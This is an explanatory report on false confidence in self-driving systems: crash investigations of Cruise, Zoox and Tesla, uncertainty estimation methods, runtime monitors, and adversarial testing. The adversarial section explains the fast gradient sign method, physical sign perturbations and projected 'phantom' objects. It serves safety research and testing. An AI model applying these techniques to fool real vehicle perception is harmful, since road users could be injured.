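False confidence can also make a fallback dangerous. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month. It stated in its recall filing that the collision detection software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and that the car had tried to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane, so the response could have been reasonable if the classification had been right. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to review the crash, found that the system had also failed to classify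 or track the woman once she was under the car, so its attempt to pull over did not account for her.

Zoox later recalled software with a related weakness. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a vehicle that had stopped or was barely moving could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying on the ground right beside it and drive off. Zoox noted that if the person was there because of a collision, a separate system would detect the impact and notify its remote staff. This reduces the dependence on a single detector, but a person can also end up beside a vehicle without a collision.

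### Tesla's warning for poor visibility

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), now sold as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver must take over if it fails. It monitors the road ahead using only cameras, so if glare or fog degrades the images, it has to detect the problem and warn the driver in time.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened investigation PE24031 into four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. NHTSA first described the suspected defect broadly, as FSD's failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and had narrowed the suspected defect to Tesla's "degradation detection system", the software meant to recognise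 when the cameras are no longer reliable.

Tesla developed this software when it began to remove radar from its driving system in mid-2021. It acts as a *runtime monitor*, a component that watches a driving system in use and raises an alarm when that system's output should not be trusted. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. At 60 mph, a car covers about 27 metres each second, so a warning one second before impact leaves an inattentive driver almost no time to understand the problem and brake.

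Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD did not detect the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not clearly state that this happened in all nine crashes. Where it did, FSD missed the vehicle and the monitor did not warn the driver in time. These two failures plausibly share a cause, since the same glare or fog can hide a vehicle and confuse software that judges visibility from camera images.

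Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to NHTSA, Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Associated Press (2026) went further, reporting that Tesla had told regulators the three crashes would not have occurred. In either account, Tesla did not claim that the update would have changed the outcome of the other six.

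On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. In the opening document, NHTSA raised concerns about the updated monitor as well as the original. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. At that point, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

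### What NHTSA asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which contains 24 questions about FSD in poor visibility. The questions show what an investigator would need to know to judge whether a driving system recognises its own limits.

For each condition that FSD can recognise, NHTSA asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver has between the alert and FSD switching off. A monitor may detect fog correctly and still fail if recognition and the alert together take more time than the driver has. NHTSA also asked Tesla to list any conditions that the system cannot recognise. No alert threshold can help with those, because the monitor has nothing to compare with it.

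NHTSA also asked for the confidence value at which the system triggers each driver alert, and for the classification threshold used by two versions of the monitoring software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For both versions, it requested counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed problems and cases where the software correctly stayed silent. These counts would show missed problems that overall accuracy can hide.

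NHTSA also asked whether software changes since April 2023, meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, had led the system to miss more real problems. Detection thresholds involve the same trade-off. For both versions of the monitor, NHTSA asked how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or dust, which would help show whether Tesla had prepared the software for the conditions in which the crashes occurred.

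A correct alert helps only if the driver notices it. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had studied how the changes affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and take over. A silent yellow message is probably easier to miss than a red one with a sound, especially for a driver not looking at the screen. But NHTSA has not said that the changes contributed to any of the nine crashes.

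The letter also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, with a question about whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to watch the road in fog.

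Tesla states in a website footnote that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. It also defends using cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's explanation that Tesla switched off radar because its camera system had become so good that radar data made the combined signal noisier. In April 2025, Tesla announced a technique called "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its evidence and whether it thinks the technique would have helped in each crash. The technique changes how the camera signal is read, so it may help less in fog or dust, which block light before it reaches the camera.

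NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter, but by early October no reply or recall appeared to be public. The legal question of whether FSD's monitor is defective remains open, although NHTSA has already reported late and missing warnings in the crashes it reviewed.

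### A robotaxi in heavy smoke

Additional types of sensor do not guarantee that a system will recognise poor visibility. Zoox's robotaxis use lidar and radar as well as cameras, but on 20 June 2026 an empty one drove into the scene of an active fire that heavy smoke had hidden. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote employee. Firefighters put out cones to close off the area only after the vehicle had backed away.

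Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its vehicles because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox first filed the recall on 8 July, before the new software was ready, and had meanwhile strengthened its measures to keep vehicles away from active fires. It released the update on 15 July. Zoox found no injuries and no similar event in its records. But its vehicles may rarely have encountered such smoke, so the lack of earlier events is weak evidence that the old software would have handled it reliably.

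This is weaker evidence of false confidence than the Las Vegas crash. Zoox left the field for the cause blank in both versions of the filing and did not publish what the system computed as the vehicle approached. The perception software may have treated the smoke as open road with high confidence, or it may have detected a problem that the planner did not act on until too late. Either would fit the description of a vehicle that braked only after it entered the scene.

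A stopped robotaxi can also cause harm by blocking firefighters. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall became public, the top US road safety official warned driverless car companies about a "clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with emergency crews.

### What crash records leave out

To identify false confidence, an investigator needs to know both what the system concluded and how confident it was, but public records rarely include its confidence. Uber's data give a sequence of labels without confidence scores, and Zoox describes a prediction as confident without giving a number. Tesla may request confidential treatment for some of its answers to NHTSA. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the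 earlier stage of the investigation were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

The same problem affects two fatal US crashes outside that investigation. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how the Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. An outsider who knows only that a car stopped cannot tell whether its software detected an obstacle that was not there, its software correctly detected a fault, or the driver caused the stop.

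Companies also do not report every relevant crash promptly or fully. NHTSA relies heavily on a standing order that requires them to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. Tesla did not report the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 until June 2024. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes like the nine it is investigating. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA on the San Francisco crash left out that its car had dragged the woman. Without that detail, the crash would have looked like one that a human driver had started and the Cruise car could hardly have avoided. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

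Even a complete record may not show how much false confidence contributed to a crash. In Tempe, a correct prediction could have changed the outcome, but so could an attentive employee, a different braking policy or Volvo's own safety system. With a Level 2 system, the driver's inattention is always a possible second cause. Even when a warning came too late, an earlier one might not have prevented the crash, because the driver might not have responded. The companies that made the software also produced the estimates of what better software would have done in Tempe and in the nine Tesla crashes.

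Finally, crash records omit confident errors that did no harm and warnings that worked. Nine crashes among millions of cars do not show how often Tesla's monitor fails, nor does one incident show how often Zoox's software would have missed smoke. Whether these systems crash more often than human drivers is a separate question. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, which would let it calculate a crash rate. To calculate how often the monitor fails, NHTSA would also need to know how many of those miles customers drove in fog, dust or glare, and how often the monitor raised an alarm in those conditions.

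## Can a driving system measure its own uncertainty and act on it?

A driving system can compute useful estimates of its own uncertainty, and in simulation the better ones rise a few seconds before most failures. Acting on these estimates is harder because dangerous moments are rare, so even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. A car that brakes hard at every alarm annoys its passengers and creates new risks.

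### Adjusting the scores

*Temperature scaling* is the method that needs the least computation. Developers divide all of a trained network's raw scores by one constant, the temperature, and choose the value that gives the lowest average loss on labelled images the network did not train on. For an overconfident network, the best value is above 1. At a temperature of 2, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the largest softmax share falls from 0.94 to 0.74. On the road, this adds one division per score.

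Temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so the network makes the same mistakes. With only two classes, it also cannot change which of two detections gets the higher score. It corrects the overall level of confidence in conditions like those of the held-out images. It does not measure epistemic uncertainty, so a horse that produces the same raw scores as a cyclist still gets the same confidence score.

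*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a list of possible answers. To make the list contain the correct class 95% of the time, developers can hold back 999 labelled objects and, for each one, compute 1 minus the share that the network gave to the correct class. They take the 950th smallest value as a cut-off. If it is 0.70, the system on the road lists every class with a share of at least 0.30. If the network gives a person a share of 0.57 for "cyclist" and 0.35 for "pedestrian", the list contains both, and the planner can allow for both.

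With n held-out objects and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the value in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. With 999 objects and a 5% error rate, that is the 950th value. If a new object comes from the same source as those 999, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This holds however bad the network is, although a bad network will produce long lists that give the planner little information.

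The argument assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the old and new objects are equally likely to appear in any order. Driving often violates this. The held-out images may show clear days while the car is in fog, and consecutive frames resemble each other, so one error can persist for seconds. The guarantee is also an average over all objects. A system could meet the 95% target by being right about nearly every car, even if it is wrong about most people pushing bicycles.

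Conformal prediction also doesn't remove false confidence. If the network gives the person a score of 0.95 for "cyclist", the list contains only that wrong label, and the error falls within the 5% that the guarantee permits. An object that the detector misses gets no list. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls conformal methods "wrappers", an apt term because they can only repackage the scores they receive.

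### Comparing several answers

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, a system can compute the same answer in several ways and measure the disagreement. *Monte Carlo dropout* does this with one network. During training, developers often switch off a random selection of neurons at each step, a technique called dropout, so that the network does not depend too heavily on a few of them. They normally disable dropout once training ends. If they leave it on, each pass of the same image through the network gives a slightly different answer. With N passes that give the answers μ₁ to μ_N and an average of μ, the uncertainty is the variance:

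σ²_model = (1/N) × Σₙ (μₙ − μ)²

Four passes over a familiar image might give steering angles of 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.0 degrees, with an average of 2.0 and a variance of 0.02. On an unfamiliar image they might give 5, −3, 4 and 2 degrees, with the same average but a variance of 9.5. Training forces the different parts of the network to give similar outputs on familiar images, but not on images far from the training data. The computation required grows with the number of passes.

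A *deep ensemble* uses several complete networks. Developers train each one on the same data but from different random starting weights, then run them all on each image and compute the same variance. This requires extra training, and the car needs enough memory and computing power to run every network. The networks can also agree and still be wrong, because they all learn from the same labels. If the annotators labelled most people pushing bicycles as cyclists, every network in the ensemble will probably repeat the error.

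Aleatoric uncertainty needs only one pass. The network outputs a variance σ² next to each prediction μ, and developers train it with this loss, where y is the true value:

loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Overstating the variance raises the first term, and understating it raises the second. For a single example, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the squared error, so over many examples the network learns to output larger variances for the kinds of image where it tends to be less accurate. But the network learns the variance from data, as it does the prediction, so the variance can be wrong on unfamiliar images for the same reasons.

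*ELMAR* (2025), a study of radar and lidar detection, lists two further approaches. One runs the model on several altered versions of the input, such as a flipped image, and compares the outputs. The other adds a separate module to estimate uncertainty, but this can make the original model less accurate.

### Comparing the scene with the training data

An *out-of-distribution score* measures how unlike the training data an input is. A simple one is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores. Unlike softmax, it depends on their overall level. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give 4.1, while −6, −9 and −10 give −5.9. A system could treat such a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar object. The score takes almost no computation, but it works only if the network produces low raw scores for unfamiliar objects, and training does not ensure that.

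Another approach adds a second network. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, a runtime monitor that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learns only from images of normal driving, so it should rebuild unfamiliar scenes badly. SelfOracle measures the rebuilding error as the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images. It fits a probability curve to the errors from normal driving and sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen small share of normal images should trigger the alarm.

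Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in 72 simulations in which they added darkness, rain or snow to a road that the driving network had learned to drive in sunshine. The monitor predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving. It had no access to the driving network, so it measured only whether the image was unusual. It could therefore raise a false alarm in an unusual scene that the car handled well, or miss a failure in a scene that looked ordinary.

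### Comparing one sensor with another

Cameras, radar and lidar measure the road by different physical means, so a gap between their results is evidence that at least one is wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on the uncertainty of each measurement. If a camera network places a person 40 metres away with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and radar places them 30 metres away with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the gap should have a standard deviation of √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1 metres. The 10-metre gap is 2.4 times that, which is suspicious but possible. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance, the usual way to combine them, gives a distance of 30.6 metres.

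If the camera network is falsely confident and reports a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the combined estimate moves to 38 metres, because the calculation now gives the camera four times as much weight as the radar. However, the gap between the two sensors' estimates is now about nine times its expected standard deviation, which is very strong evidence of an error. Combining sensors can therefore spread one sensor's false confidence to the whole system, but a separate check for disagreement can expose it.

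*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that current fusion models rely heavily on the camera, so attacks on the camera badly degrade detection and depth estimates. It proposes that future systems estimate each sensor's uncertainty and use disagreement as a warning while driving, but it does not test such a monitor. *RAF* (2026) describes a working system that estimates how reliable each part of the camera image is and suppresses the parts degraded by weather. The system improved detection overall, but it does not yet estimate the reliability of lidar or radar.

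Disagreement between sensors is an unreliable warning when several of them fail together. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, rain, fog and snow degrade cameras and lidar before radar. In fog, the camera and lidar may both miss an obstacle that the radar detects, and a system that follows the majority would ignore the radar. The sensors can also agree on a wrong answer because their networks share a gap in the training data, such as a type of object that nobody labelled.

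Two sensors fail together far more often when their failures share a cause than when they are independent. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If instead fog is present 1% of the time, and each sensor misses 50% of pedestrians in fog and 0.5% otherwise, each still misses about 1% overall. But both miss the same pedestrian about 25 times in 10,000 cases, nearly all of them in fog.

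Simulators can hide this problem. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) explains that bad weather in the widely used CARLA driving simulator mainly affects the camera images and leaves lidar and radar close to ideal. A disagreement check tested there will compare the camera with a clean lidar signal, which may not be available in real fog. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) notes that perception remains inconsistent in heavy rain, fog, snow and low light even when systems combine several sensors.

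### How to score an uncertainty estimate

Researchers also use ranking measures, because calibration error does not show whether a system's scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than chance. If two errors have uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.2, and three correct answers have 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the error has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

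A second measure is the error rate among the cases that the system accepts. Testers set aside the most uncertain cases and count the errors in the rest. For the two detectors compared earlier, which each made 100 errors in 1,000 cases, setting aside the 100 least certain cases might remove 80 of the first one's errors but only 10 of the second's. The error rate would then fall to 2.2% for the first and stay at 10% for the second. Plotting this rate against the share of cases accepted shows how much it changes as the system rejects more cases. In a moving car, though, rejecting a case means slowing down or starting a fallback, since the planner cannot skip part of the road.

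A warning also has to come early enough to act on. At 60 mph, a car three seconds from a stationary obstacle is about 80 metres away. Braking at 7 m/s², it stops in about 51 metres, so it can still avoid the obstacle if it starts to brake within about 1.1 seconds. Software can react that fast, but a driver who first has to look up and understand the scene may not be able to.

### What the estimates predict in simulation

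*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared dropout and ensembles with SelfOracle. The tests used DAVE-2, a small NVIDIA network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. The data came from earlier simulations with 265 failures, in which the car left its track. Some happened in mild or severe bad weather, and others in sunshine because researchers had deliberately trained the driving network badly. The table gives averages over all three conditions and over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

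| Method | Alarms that were right | Failures predicted | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 12.8 ms |

The ensemble of five networks was faster and more precise than dropout. Increasing it to 50 networks reduced false alarms but didn't predict more failures. Each network occupied only 4.7 MB, but running five copies of a large commercial perception network would take far more computing resources. Both ensembles predicted every failure one second ahead but only 84% of them three seconds ahead, when the warning would have been most useful.

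SelfOracle, which judges only the images, predicted 95% of the failures in severe weather but only 57% of those by badly trained networks in sunshine, where the images resembled its own training data. The ensemble of five predicted 92% of the failures in sunshine. Its advantage may be smaller in a working car, because the ensembles scored recorded images from simulations in which other networks had been steering. The task was also simple, as the car only had to keep to a track at 30 mph.

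*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tests a monitor on a complete driving system, Baidu's Apollo, running in the CARLA simulator. The monitor is trained on recorded simulations labelled by whether a crash followed. It reads the detected objects, their predicted paths, the planned path and the control commands from the last five frames (a quarter of a second of driving), and scores the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. This takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

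The monitor's AUROC was 0.92 at a busy intersection and 0.77 on a highway where other cars cut in. It gave a median warning of 2.8 seconds at the intersection, compared with 1.1 seconds for a simple rule based on time to collision. On the highway, its median warning was 4.2 seconds, and it raised an alarm in all 25 test runs that ended in a crash.

The highway result is less impressive because the published percentages imply that the monitor also raised at least one alarm in 42 of the 50 runs without a crash. Some of the alarms before crashes may therefore have been coincidences, including early ones that lengthened the median warning time. Cheng and colleagues chose a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe frames, but their figures imply that it flagged about 7% in the test. With a stricter threshold, the monitor raised alarms in 30 of the safe runs and missed four of the 25 crashes.

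Cheng and colleagues then used the monitor's errors to choose further simulations for training. After six more hours of simulation, the monitor flagged 56% of the dangerous highway frames, up from 49%, but only 25% of its highway alarms were correct, up from 22%.

### Watching the planned path

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for end-to-end systems that checks whether the planned path is likely to lead to trouble, without estimating the network's uncertainty. The monitor uses camera images to map nearby objects and projects their motion three seconds ahead, gradually enlarging each vehicle's predicted outline to allow for errors. If recent checks repeatedly find a likely collision or a missed stop signal, or if the car has stalled, a simpler rule-based driver takes over. The end-to-end system regains control after 20 clear checks in a row.

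Wang and colleagues tested Argus with three end-to-end systems on 220 short CARLA routes. With Argus, the systems completed 33% to 40% of routes without a violation, up from 14% to 17%. Argus took over before 94% of violations, and 64% of its takeovers were necessary.

The headline result, a 150% improvement in driving score, is harder to interpret because it averages a 54% gain on the short routes with a 247% gain on 20 long ones, where the original scores were all below 1 out of 100. No system, with or without Argus, completed a long route without a violation. The rule-based driver also treats braking at 20 m/s² as comfortable, although an ordinary car can manage only about half that on a dry road.

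Argus can catch a confident but dangerous plan because it does not depend on the planner's confidence, but it still depends on the camera images. If its perception misses a pedestrian, it will classify a path through that person as safe. It takes about 365 milliseconds to compute its map, which keeps pace with the slow research systems in the test but is long for a car at speed. When Wang and colleagues gave Argus perfect information from the simulator, it took over before 97% of violations, but 31% of its takeovers were unnecessary.

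### Why most alarms can be false

The rarity of danger limits how far anyone can trust an alarm. Imagine 100,000 road segments, of which 100 have conditions that degrade the sensors. A monitor catches 95 of the 100 and raises false alarms on only 1% of the others. That 1% comes to 999 segments, so the monitor raises 1,094 alarms and only 95 of them, about 9%, are right. In general, if a share b of segments is degraded, and the monitor flags a share r of these and a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

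r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Catching the last five degraded segments would barely change the result. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to below 0.1%. Designers can reduce false alarms by improving the monitor or, more easily, by raising the alarm threshold. If a higher threshold cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1% but catches only 60 of the 100 degraded segments, the share of correct alarms rises to 38%. The car is then much more pleasant to use, but it misses 40 degraded segments instead of 5.

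AUROC ignores how common errors are, so a monitor can score well even if most of its alarms are false. In the highway test of Apollo, 3.8% of frames fell within three seconds of a crash, far more than in ordinary driving, yet only 22% of the flagged frames were dangerous. On an ordinary road, where dangerous frames are much rarer, that percentage would be lower for the same monitor.

An alarm with a 9% chance of being right can still be useful. Before the alarm, the chance that a segment is degraded is 0.1%, so the alarm raises it almost ninetyfold. That probability can justify easing off the accelerator or increasing the distance to the car ahead, which do little harm if the alarm is false. It is a much weaker reason for an emergency stop on a motorway.

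### Phantom braking

Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a car slows suddenly for no visible reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation of this problem in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA received 1,182 complaints directly and counted about 25,900 reports in total after removing duplicates from Tesla's records. It identified no collisions.

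Some of Tesla's data matched the start of its move away from radar in mid-2021. This is consistent with the loss of a second sensor that could have confirmed an empty road, although NHTSA did not name that loss as the cause. Tesla released software updates aimed at unexpected braking in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, so they are an imperfect measure of how often the cars braked unexpectedly.

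NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said it had not ruled out a defect. Its report does not describe what the updates changed. Tesla may have raised a detection threshold, improved the detector, or both.

The case shows how strong the pressure to reduce false alarms can be. Drivers notice needless braking and can complain about it the same day, while a missed hazard usually passes without harm or complaint. A company that tunes its software to customer reports will therefore hear far more about false alarms than about misses. Uber's one-second braking delay before the Tempe crash was a documented response to the same concern about false alarms. NHTSA is still investigating the opposite error at Tesla, where a visibility monitor missed poor conditions or warned too late.

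### Slowing down and leaving more room

A planner can adjust its driving gradually as uncertainty changes, rather than only when an alarm goes off. The simplest rule is to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which the system can reliably detect an obstacle. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s² can travel at about 67 mph when that distance is 80 metres. If fog halves the distance, the safe speed falls to about 46 mph. The rule works only if the system has measured the loss of range, so it needs an uncertainty estimate that covers objects the detector might miss.

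The planner can also keep further away from objects whose position is uncertain. A margin of three standard deviations is 0.6 metres when the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, and 1.5 metres when it is 0.5. But a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If it stays in the middle, it can't pass an object at the edge of the lane with a 1.5-metre margin, and has to change lanes or stop.

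*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of planning on openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. The original software already used confidence scores. It steered along a weighted average of the left lane line, the right lane line and a path predicted by the network, giving more weight to those with higher scores. When the researchers placed a misleading patch on the road, confidence in both lane lines fell, as it should have. The software then gave more weight to the predicted path, but this came from the same network and the patch had bent it too. The change in weighting made the steering worse, and the car drifted out of its lane.

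Jiao and colleagues changed how the system responded when confidence fell below a threshold. Their version ran the image through the network 20 times with dropout and added the resulting variance to the network's own estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. It moved each lane boundary inwards by one standard deviation, so greater uncertainty left a narrower area to drive in, and it relied more on the boundary with the smaller uncertainty. It also reused the most confident output from the last 0.35 seconds and slowed the car. The whole process ran about 20 times a second.

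At 20 m/s (45 mph) in a simulator, the patch pushed the original system 0.8 to 1.2 metres off course, enough to leave the lane. The modified system drifted by 0.1 to 0.4 metres and stayed in its lane. Across 12 versions of the patch, the modifications reduced the drift by 55% to 91%. The tests covered only one type of attack, and an attacker who knew about the defence might design a patch that keeps confidence high. Jiao and colleagues also did not measure how often worn lane markings or shadows would make their system slow down needlessly, the error that Tesla's customers complained about.

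Too much caution can also cause failures. Wang and colleagues varied the margins that Argus adds around vehicles and pedestrians in a small test of ten routes. The car completed four routes without a violation with no extra margin, six with moderate margins and only two with very wide ones. Both the moderate and the widest margins caught every violation in advance, but with the widest, more than half of the resulting takeovers were unnecessary. Argus also treats stalling in the road as a hazard in itself. Stopping is safe only if the location is safe and the traffic behind has time to react, and a planner has to judge both with the same sensors whose output it has just flagged as uncertain.

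## What does adversarial testing reveal?

Adversarial testing shows that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. An attacker can manipulate uncertainty estimates in much the same way. However, attacks that work on research models often fail on production cars, partly because a car's response depends on many images rather than one.

### Small changes that add up

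A network's raw score depends on every pixel, so tiny changes can have a large effect if they all push the score in the same direction. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds the results to get a raw score for "cyclist". The weights have an average absolute value of 0.02. For the person pushing the bicycle, the score is −1, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.27.

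A tester now shifts each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The weights average 0.02 in size, so each shift raises the score by an average of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. All 10,000 shifts together raise it by 4, from −1 to 3, and the probability of "cyclist" becomes 0.95.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. With n inputs, an average absolute weight m and a shift of ε per input, shifts chosen to raise the score increase it by εmn. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because most of the shifts cancel out. If every weight in the example had an absolute value of 0.02, random shifts would typically move the score by only about 0.04. A network can therefore cope with ordinary camera noise and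 still fail when someone chooses the direction of each shift.

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but its gradient provides similar information. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in the *fast gradient sign method*, which produces an altered image x̃, called an *adversarial example*:

x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, so the method moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Training also uses gradients of the loss, but it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, while this method changes only the image.

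The classifier's confidence does not reveal the error, because the change that causes the error also raises the wrong class's score. In the linear example, shifting each pixel by 0.005 raises the probability of "cyclist" to 0.50, shifting by 0.01 raises it to 0.73, and shifting by 0.02 raises it to 0.95, so the classifier is unsure only over a narrow range of shifts. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied their method to small colour photographs, one network misclassified 87% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97% in the wrong labels.

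A network trained on altered images of handwritten digits misclassified 18% of new altered digits, compared with 89% for a network without this training. But its average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81%, so the training removed most of the errors without making the rest easy to detect.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. This explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie in the same linear region of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that the two images lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. A strictly linear explanation therefore fails for the networks tested, although small effects could still add up across several regions. The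 attack method needs only the gradient, so it works whether or not the explanation is right.

### Setting up a test

Testers begin with a *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker knows and can change. In a *white-box* test, they have full access to the network and can compute its gradients. In a *black-box* test, they may see the network's outputs or have no access at all. Without access, they can develop an attack on a substitute model and try it on the target. This often works in the laboratory because networks with different designs and training data tend to misclassify the same altered images.

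Testers must also limit how much they change the input, since any network will fail if they replace the whole image. They may cap the change to each pixel or confine it to a sticker covering part of a sign. Some simulations instead vary the behaviour of reckless road users, but the tests in this section change only what the sensors, the network or the planner receives.

Testers search within the limit for the most damaging change. If they have access to the gradient, they can use it to take many small steps, returning to the permitted range whenever a step goes beyond it. If they can see only the network's scores, they can try changes one at a time and keep those that lower the score of the correct class. Random fault injection differs mainly in that testers do not choose each fault for its effect on the network's answer.

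The same attack can succeed by one pass criterion and fail by another. For example, a network may misread a stop sign in half of the camera images while the car still stops at every sign. Several of the studies below report errors but not confidence scores or alarms, so they do not show whether the system was confident when it failed.

### Altered signs and projected objects

Early attacks changed digital images directly, but an attacker outside the car has to change something the camera can see. In 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues introduced Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), a method for altering real objects such as stop signs. A pattern that fools the camera in one image may fail in the next as the distance, angle or light changes. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), RP2 looks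 for a single pattern that works on average across many such conditions. It also keeps the pattern within the surface of the sign and favours colours that a printer can reproduce.

In 2020, Nassi and colleagues demonstrated a different kind of physical attack. They projected images of people or road signs, called "phantoms", onto surfaces, and some driver assistance systems treated them as real. The attack doesn't depend on tiny changes to pixels. A network that labels a projected person "pedestrian" has recognised the picture correctly, so a high confidence score is unsurprising. The error is treating a flat picture as a solid object, which a comparison with radar or lidar could expose.

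### Why attacks often failed on production cars

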